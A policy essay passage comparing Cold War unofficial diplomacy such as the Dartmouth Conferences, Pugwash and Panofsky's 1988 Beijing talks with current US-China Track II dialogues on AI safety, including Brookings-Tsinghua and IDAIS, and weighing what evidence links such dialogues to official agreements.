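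AI may be prone to the same spiral, since satellites cannot photograph software and each side can easily overestimate the other. But the difficulty of observing software also makes reassurances hard to check. Founders Pledge reports that Chinese delegates at a nuclear dialogue it helped fund told the Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, and adds that nobody should take such a statement at face value.

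Besides hearing the statements, participants can see who comes, who defers to whom, and whether the other delegates treat an eminent safety researcher with respect or ignore her. Chinese participants often read out prepared positions in the formal sessions and talk more candidly afterwards, which is why organisers told Founders Pledge that the real progress happens at the bar. At Dartmouth, it happened over tennis. Everyone also assumes that both governments will get a report. One participant in talks on AI and biological risks was sure that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the visitors, and did not mind, because the message would reach Beijing faster that way.

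Founders Pledge also argues that outside experts can provide a "diplomatic subsidy" by doing work for which officials lack the time or the training. Its main example is the dispute over how to verify a nuclear test ban, which had also taken Cousins to the Black Sea. The Soviets disliked the American proposal for on-site inspectors, so scientists at Pugwash suggested "black box" seismic detectors that could tell earthquakes from explosions. Glenn Seaborg and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The treaty did not use the detectors, but Founders Pledge thinks the proposal got deadlocked talks moving again.

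Seaborg also praised Cousins's meeting with Khrushchev, so he vouched for two separate unofficial contributions to the same treaty. Both may well have helped, but it is hard to believe either was indispensable. Founders Pledge itself warns that self-promotion makes some claims for unofficial talks difficult to evaluate, though it considers the evidence on Pugwash and the test ban strong.

It is also unclear how much technical problem-solving AI talks need. CISS argues in a Chinese-language article that experts at IDAIS and in various Track II talks have already discussed many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacle is now political. If so, technical help from outside experts is less useful than it was in the test-ban talks, where both governments wanted a treaty but could not agree on how to verify compliance.

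Dialogues also give people knowledge of the other side that some later take into government, as Kennan and Rostow did within months of the first Dartmouth meeting. Founders Pledge retells a story in which Henry Kissinger, invited to Prague through Pugwash in 1967, learned that Moscow was worried about a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing, two years before he became national security adviser. But Founders Pledge doubts that Pugwash was decisive, since the opening to China might have been obvious to anyone in that job.

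The argument with the most direct support from AI is that unofficial talks can survive when official ones stop. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two governments held one official meeting on AI, in May 2024, and then none for more than two years. CISS's dialogue with Brookings kept meeting during that time. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize-contest essay, argues that cooperation on AI governance research intensified while cooperation on policy broke down. However, survival is a fairly easy test, because a dialogue that neither government cares about will also survive.

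Founders Pledge thinks its strongest argument is that dialogues can draw a government's attention to a danger it has overlooked. Foreign donors cannot simply pay for policy campaigns in China, but they can pay for a meeting, usually at $100,000 to $300,000 a session, where participants raise the danger directly with scientists and elder statesmen who have access to the leadership. Matthew Evangelista, who studied Pugwash's contacts in the Soviet Union, found that centralisation sometimes helped those contacts influence policy, because an idea with the general secretary's support could prevail over the military and the rest of the bureaucracy. China's party-state copied the Soviet structure, and Xi Jinping has concentrated power further, so Founders Pledge thinks the same might happen there.

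It rightly calls this a major uncertainty. The Soviet moderates in Evangelista's account won their arguments under Gorbachev, who was looking for new ideas, but a centralised system can suppress ideas its leader dislikes just as effectively.

The best evidence that unofficial talks can matter with China comes from a military scare in 2020 that did not involve AI. That summer, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former Pentagon policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised the fear in Track II and Track 1.5 talks. Their concern reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used the official defence telephone link to tell their counterparts that no attack was coming. The part about the unofficial talks rests on one anonymous source. But the account includes a specific message, a route and an official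 response, which Saunders and Voorhees could not offer for most of their claims about Dartmouth.

### Deniability

R. David Edelman, a former American official with seven years in the Brookings dialogue, made a more modest case in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded that summer. He assumed that the two governments do not trust each other, but said they share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends and in keeping terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Private experts can look for possible overlap between the two countries' policies while their governments keep "total deniability". Officials can then use some of the ideas or reject them, as they do with the reports of the UN expert group on cybersecurity that Edelman took part in. He added that people in government do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies.

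This is very close to the reasoning that Cousins attributed to Eisenhower, although Edelman compared the AI talks with US-Soviet contacts during the Cold War only in general terms. His approach also requires less of the participants than building trust would, because they don't have to think better of the other side. Its drawback is that deniability lets a government adopt an idea without admitting where it came from, so it will rarely be possible to prove that the dialogue helped.

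### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues of this kind between China and the West, Kimmel reported in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* in September 2026. Most attract little notice. One met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described its participants as influential experts with close government ties.

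The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is one of the two best-known unofficial US-China dialogues on AI. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side has a standing team of experts on security and technology. Two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue for at least its first five years. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024) describes the meetings as discreet and held in neutral countries, but at least two rounds took place in Munich, and Germany is an American ally.

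More than 30 people attended the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Da Wei, the director of CISS. According to CISS (2025), they used specific scenarios to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers and what to do about each tier, and ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. More than 40 people attended the next round, in Munich in February 2026. CISS (2026) reports that they tried to clarify what each side means by "loss of control" and discussed how AI might affect nuclear and biological security.

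Much of the published work is about terminology. The teams began a glossary with six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to write common ones. By mid-2026 each team had issued three reports on terminology. Terminology matters because two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreigners.

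By April 2024 the teams had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have contributed to their agreement, but the only evidence is the order of events, as with the trade proposals that followed the Kiev conference, and the principle is simple enough for either government to have thought of it alone. The presidents' agreement clearly influenced the dialogue, since the Dubai round took it as the starting point for its own nuclear discussion. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, now suggests that Track II talks could begin to work out which other strategic weapons the principle should cover. If officials later took up an answer from those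 talks, that would be better evidence that the talks influence governments.

Ryan Hass, who hosted Edelman on the podcast, said that some rounds seem to achieve nothing and then the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. This fits what Saunders remembered of the task forces, though one would expect the organisers of a slow dialogue to say so.

### The scientists' dialogue

Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. According to the announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the aims were to build a shared understanding of the risks, including human extinction, and to contribute to talks between governments. The group has since met in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026, according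 to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The series is organised by the Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI. Founders Pledge recommends FAR.AI to donors partly because of this connection.

Its main product is a signed public statement. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that in Beijing, where the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI was a partner, Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton called for limits that no AI system should cross, such as a ban on copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In a passage quoted by Silicon UK, the signatories wrote that humanity "again" had to coordinate to avert a catastrophe, which alludes to the Cold War but not to any particular conference. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About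 AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reported that Hinton and more than 20 others signed another statement in Shanghai. The London declaration dealt with losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

Guest and colleagues explain that a public text might be worth having because, if experts in both countries are known to be worried, each government has less reason to think that the other will ignore safety and that its own precautions would be wasted. Founders Pledge adds that a joint statement may ease the suspicion that one side is trying to trick the other into slowing down. Getting Yao and Hinton to sign the same text is an achievement, but Yao is a university dean in Beijing, and his signature does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

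### How they compare with Dartmouth

| | Dartmouth in the Cold War | Brookings-Tsinghua | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | Prominent citizens from many fields; later more policy experts | Security and technology experts, some of them former officials | Leading AI scientists |
| **Returning members** | Some regulars at the main conferences; little turnover in the regional task force | Standing teams on each side | A core that returns; Yao signed the first three statements |
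| **Secrecy** | Off the record; few joint statements after the early meetings | Private, with short public notices and a glossary | Public statements with named signatories |
| **Agenda** | The whole US-Soviet relationship | AI and international security | Extreme risks from advanced AI |
| **Working groups** | Task forces from 1982 | No separate task forces known | None known |
| **Access to officials** | Briefings before, meetings during, reports after | Through former officials and informal briefings | Mainly through public appeals and the scientists' own standing |

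The list of signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows Hinton returning as well, in Beijing and Venice before Shanghai.

On most of these points, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue looks like one of Dartmouth's task forces without the larger conference. It has two national teams, a single subject and many of the same people each time. IDAIS is closer to Pugwash, which is presumably why people who write about it make that comparison.

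Guest and colleagues recommend many practices that Dartmouth also used, although they drew them from Pugwash, handbooks on Track II diplomacy and their own experience. They want organisers to keep secret who said what, leave time for socialising, and send a deadlocked question to a smaller group. They are undecided about turnover among participants, because newcomers bring new relationships while returning participants deepen existing ones. They also want funders whom neither side distrusts. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States by taking money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism.

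They favour neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and participants from other countries, so that the talks feel less like a contest between two powers. Dartmouth, by contrast, was bilateral and usually met in one of the two countries. This put delegates close to the host country's officials, which is how Americans came to talk with Kosygin and Vorontsov. An AI dialogue that never meets in Washington or Beijing probably gives up some of this access in return for making people more comfortable.

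Dartmouth's breadth is also missing. This may be sensible, because a narrow agenda lets participants concentrate on risks that both governments recognise. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for official AI talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six came from Track II and AI safety work. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly everything. The sample was small and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so this is only weak evidence. But like the Dartmouth memoirs, it suggests caution about participants' judgement, since people who expect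 talks to fail are less likely to spend years attending them.

Neither AI dialogue has much in common with the 1960 meeting of choreographers, playwrights and economists in Hanover. The nearest present-day equivalent is the *U.S.-China People's Dialogue*, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and CISS have run every year since 2023. It brings together people from business, culture, sport and education, but they discuss the value of personal contacts between the two countries, not AI.

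An unofficial US-China Dialogue ran from 1984 to 2002, but evidence that Dartmouth inspired it is hard to find. The Kettering Foundation may also have run its own dialogue with China, though this is unconfirmed. If it did, that dialogue would be a closer precedent than any with the Soviets, because it would show how Dartmouth's methods worked with Chinese participants.

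## Objections to the comparison, and the replies

### Scientists or generalists

Most of Dartmouth's delegates were not scientists, so evidence that physicists at Pugwash changed a government's mind is of little help in judging what a banker or a choreographer could do.

Scientists have long argued about whether they should be involved in arms control at all. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019), a history of talks on nuclear weapons between American and Chinese scientists, describes a 1958 vote by President Eisenhower's science advisers on whether a test ban would be good for the United States. Herbert York, who had run a weapons laboratory, objected that the question was beyond their competence. Jerome Wiesner agreed that they were not experts on arms control but told York that nobody else was either, and AI researchers could give much the same answer today.

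The usual argument for involving scientists is that they can agree on technical facts whatever their governments want. Wolfgang Panofsky, a particle physicist, led the American side in technical talks in Geneva in 1959 on detecting nuclear explosions in space. Whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviets thought verification would be easier than the Americans did, the view that suited Moscow. Panofsky concluded that the attempt to separate science from politics had been "essentially a failure". His talks were official, and scientists at an unofficial meeting might have felt freer to disagree with their own side. But his experience is a reason to doubt that Chinese and American researchers will settle how to verify an AI agreement simply because they are researchers.

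### Pugwash and the missile treaty

The best example of scientists' influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, reduced to one each in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* that Soviet contacts with Western scientists at the Pugwash conferences helped persuade the Soviet government to accept these limits.

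His argument starts with American scientists, who had come to think missile defences were dangerous. If one side could shoot down incoming warheads, the other would build more of them to get through. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because defences cope better with a damaged enemy's retaliation than with a full attack. The Americans persuaded influential Soviet scientists of this at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it. The Soviet scientists then took the argument to their leaders, who agreed to limits.

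There is good evidence that the Americans changed Soviet minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical. He was more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans, and two American scientists who had met him before and after credited the meetings. Some Soviet critics of missile defence who never went to Pugwash reached similar conclusions by themselves or by reading American debates. But those debates were about American interests, and a visiting American could explain why limits would suit the Soviet Union too.

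It is harder to show that the scientists then persuaded the leadership, though they certainly had access to it. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. But hardly any record survives of a scientist making the case to a leader directly.

The leaders also may not have needed persuading. They wanted an arms agreement with Washington, and American officials were making the same strategic argument to them. They may also have decided that missile defence did not work, in which case they lost little by giving it up, though Evangelista thinks they still had hopes for the technology. The surviving evidence fits both views about equally well, so the chance that they would have signed anyway is perhaps one in two.

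Admirers of Pugwash still tend to call the treaty a big win for unofficial diplomacy, but 50-50 odds don't justify that claim. They have a reasonable argument for studying Pugwash, which is that if a few dialogues produce nearly all the benefit, the most successful cases matter most to a funder. But picking Pugwash because it is famous for succeeding shows how much a dialogue can achieve, not how much the next one probably will. The treaty's effects were also mixed. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and the treaty may have mattered more as the start of a series of agreements.

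Even Panofsky, speaking to a Chinese audience in 1988, credited a separate group rather than Pugwash with helping to persuade the Soviets that offence and defence were connected. Paul Doty, later a co-chairman of Dartmouth's Arms Control Task Force, led that group. Wang says that Doty, Panofsky and two other scientists also informally advised Henry Kissinger when he was responsible for arms control. This is firmer evidence of access to power than any on the Soviet side.

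Scientists were useful in this case because one side had not yet accepted a technical argument that was central to the dispute. If the main obstacle to agreement on AI is now political, as CISS believes, former officials and other generalists may be just as useful.

### Chinese scientists and arms control

Guest and colleagues point out that Chinese participants had little to do with Pugwash during the Cold War, and suggest that the Soviet Union may be a better guide to today's China than Cold War China is. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan did attend several early conferences. But in 1963, when Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the chief organiser of China's bomb project, for a report on the test ban that Cousins had worked to achieve, Zhu titled the report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam".

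A closer precedent began 25 years later. In May 1988 Panofsky went to Beijing to propose the kind of private talks that his committee at the US National Academy of Sciences was already holding with Soviet scientists. His work advising the Chinese government on a particle collider gave him a convenient reason to be there. About thirty people came to hear him, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. The only other American in the room was an undergraduate Panofsky had recruited to take notes.

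The Chinese scientists asked Panofsky who paid for his committee, and he said private foundations did. They also asked whether its advice influenced the US government, and he said he could not be certain. When somebody asked what other US-Soviet discussions existed, he mentioned Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conferences. He said these also tried to influence public opinion, whereas his own committee's talks were completely private. This was a little unfair to Dartmouth, which kept the press out, but it is a rare record of someone describing Dartmouth to Chinese participants in such talks.

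Zhu stayed away, but T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist who knew both men, brought them together over lunch the next day. Zhu promised to do his best. The first formal meeting followed in October, and in 1991 Zhu became chairman of a permanent Chinese group. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

Wang says only that the talks may have helped convince the Chinese authorities, and one episode shows why he is careful. The Americans urged China to give up using nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as engineering. The physicist He Zuoxiu resisted them but later changed his mind, and so did the government. However, He Zuoxiu said he had worked out for himself that the pollution would be unacceptable. The Chinese weapons scientists also had their own reasons for coming. Deng Xiaoping had overruled the weapons programme's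 managers in 1986 and ended atmospheric testing, and the scientists wanted to know what arms control might bring next.

Panofsky could also offer scientific knowledge that China wanted. China was a decade or more behind in many sciences, and American visitors who lectured on physics or computers could use their welcome to bring up nuclear weapons. An American AI researcher cannot easily do the same, because US export controls are meant to prevent Americans from helping China catch up.

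### Delegates who answer to the state

Everyone in Zhu's group was a government employee, although the group came to operate under a nominally non-governmental peace association, much as the Soviet Peace Committee had organised the Soviet side of Dartmouth. Hu Side, a weapons designer who took part in the October 1988 meeting, recalled that the delegates reported to Zhu every night and that Zhu suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky began to tell Zhu how the talks had gone and found him uninterested in the details.

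Guest and colleagues think Chinese participants in AI talks will likewise be closer to their government, on average, than Americans are to theirs, which may limit what they can say and affect how others interpret it. The objection is that people this close to their government cannot really take part in a dialogue. In May 1988 Panofsky openly criticised American nuclear doctrine, while several Chinese speakers explained their government's policy and none questioned it.

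But the same people also gave the Americans useful information. Hu said he saw little value in a treaty that banned only tests above a certain size, because the hardest part of a weapon to develop could usually be tested below the limit. In private conversations that October, other participants said that China had softened its conditions for joining official arms talks. A more independent professor could not have said this with authority. When one Chinese scientist worried that people with government funding would not count as independent, Panofsky replied that the talks would still be valuable because each side could brief its government.

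This reply works well if the purpose is to exchange information, but less well for joint public statements like those of IDAIS, which persuade only readers who believe the signatories speak for themselves. The prospect of exchanging information also gives Beijing another reason to send people who follow instructions. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that official AI talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and officials in Beijing can read that argument too.

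### Leaks and lost reputations

Guest and colleagues also warn that talks on AI safety could do harm. They and people they know have repeatedly seen listeners respond to warnings of catastrophe by becoming keener to build powerful AI. They advise facilitators to concentrate on accidents, which threaten everyone, and to spend little time on military uses, because discussing those encourages people to think about winning. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue does not follow this advice, since its whole subject is AI and national security. That choice is somewhat defensible, because human control of weapons is one of the few things on which the two governments have agreed.

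Participants might also give away technical knowledge. Someone who explains how to make an AI system safe may have to explain how it works, which could speed up development or help more groups build dangerous systems. Employers who fear this may refuse to let their researchers attend. Guest and colleagues suggest remedies including rules against sharing technical details, careful selection of participants, more conceptual topics, and perhaps leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced systems.

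They think the danger is fairly small, because a researcher who wants to share an idea can simply publish it, and Americans and Chinese are already wary of each other. Zhu's career suggests they are right, since ordinary university teaching can spread far more knowledge than a conference about safety. China's Nationalist government sent him to the United States in 1946 to learn how to make atomic bombs. Security rules kept him from the secrets, so he took a doctorate in nuclear physics at the University of Michigan, then went home and helped run the bomb project for the Communists.

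The history of the Pugwash conferences also supports the worry about reputations. Several people associated with Pugwash lost influence at home because others thought they were dealing improperly with the enemy. The Johnson administration avoided the conferences for fear that opponents would accuse it of consorting with communist stooges. Others thought Pugwash was too anti-communist. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting hawks as well as doves, making it clear that nobody represents a government, and perhaps keeping some names private. However, Paul Berg, the main organiser of the Asilomar conference on DNA research, thought that having journalists there made its recommendations more legitimate, which counts against secrecy.

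Officials may also suspect private citizens of trying to conduct foreign policy. Panofsky's committee avoided this by keeping the government informed. Before the October 1988 meeting, its members spent a day preparing in Washington, where State Department officials briefed them. The American ambassador in Beijing also encouraged them and advised Panofsky on how to chair the sessions. An AI dialogue could easily do the same, though it would lose some independence.

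### Private firms and fast change

Edelman, the former official in the Brookings dialogue, noted on Brookings' podcast that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came mainly from private companies with help from universities. No state has a monopoly on it. Many of Panofsky's counterparts had designed the weapons they were discussing and worked for the government that owned them. A group of professors and former officials could agree completely on how to develop AI safely and still be unable to change what a company does.

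This is also an argument for unofficial talks, because companies can attend them. Edelman pointed out that intergovernmental meetings generally leave companies out. Guest and colleagues suggest some subjects that companies could discuss. In a survey of 51 experts, 98 per cent agreed that AI laboratories should assess the risks of powerful models before releasing them, test them for dangerous abilities and commission outside audits. The experts all seem to have been Western, so participants in a dialogue could find out whether Chinese experts agree and discuss in detail what these practices would involve. Excluding the researchers who build the most advanced systems, as a precaution against leaks, would mean losing some of the people best able to answer these questions. Inviting companies' safety researchers might be a workable compromise.

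The speed of AI development is a harder problem. The Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have changed its mind eight years before the missile treaty, and Panofsky took three years to get from his first meeting in Beijing to a permanent Chinese group. AI systems change within months, so a dialogue that moved at either pace might not finish studying a danger until after it had arrived.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the lasting products of a dialogue are acquaintances and a shared vocabulary, which don't go out of date with each new AI model. American and Soviet scientists, for example, already knew each other when their governments became interested in limiting missile defences. This reply is persuasive, but it supports long-running dialogues more than new ones.

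### Whether unofficial talks reach governments

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks on AI. Ryan Hass called that meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast. He said the diplomats had not prepared properly, so the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. This counts against the claim that unofficial talks help prepare official ones, since finding out what the other side expects is one of the easiest things to do in such talks. Perhaps the officials did not ask the dialogue's participants, but then the dialogue had less influence than its supporters hope.

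Official talks revived under President Trump. During his state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to a new round (Fudan University, 2026). Fudan's centre for AI governance thought the prospects for long-term cooperation were promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. By July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was getting ahead (Asia Times, 2026).

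On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By the end of that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments had agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

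The United States and China announced their AI dialogue under different names. In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and China calls it an "AI Dialogue". Yet the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is probably harmless, but the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary was meant to identify differences of this kind.

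On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own unofficial dialogue with CISS, that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which could make a large difference in practice. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). It is hard to find reports that the separate round of AI talks planned for November took place.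 The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Several of these ideas had appeared in unofficial work first. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams called for human oversight of AI weapons well before the Shenzhen agreement, and in 2023 Guest and colleagues listed testing before release and better monitoring of incidents among the subjects worth discussing. But Guest and colleagues drew their subjects from already prominent proposals, and officials could have come across them almost anywhere. Documents or official statements tracing any of the agreements to an unofficial dialogue are hard to find. Edelman himself doesn't think unofficial talks can ever claim better access than official ones, and hopes only that they contribute better ideas.

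The earlier Chinese case also casts some doubt on the argument that unofficial talks continue when official ones stop. Panofsky's committee and its Chinese counterparts planned to meet again in the United States in 1989 or 1990, but Wang found that the meeting apparently never happened, most likely because the National Academy of Sciences had suspended exchanges after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The talks resumed in October 1991, three years after the last session.
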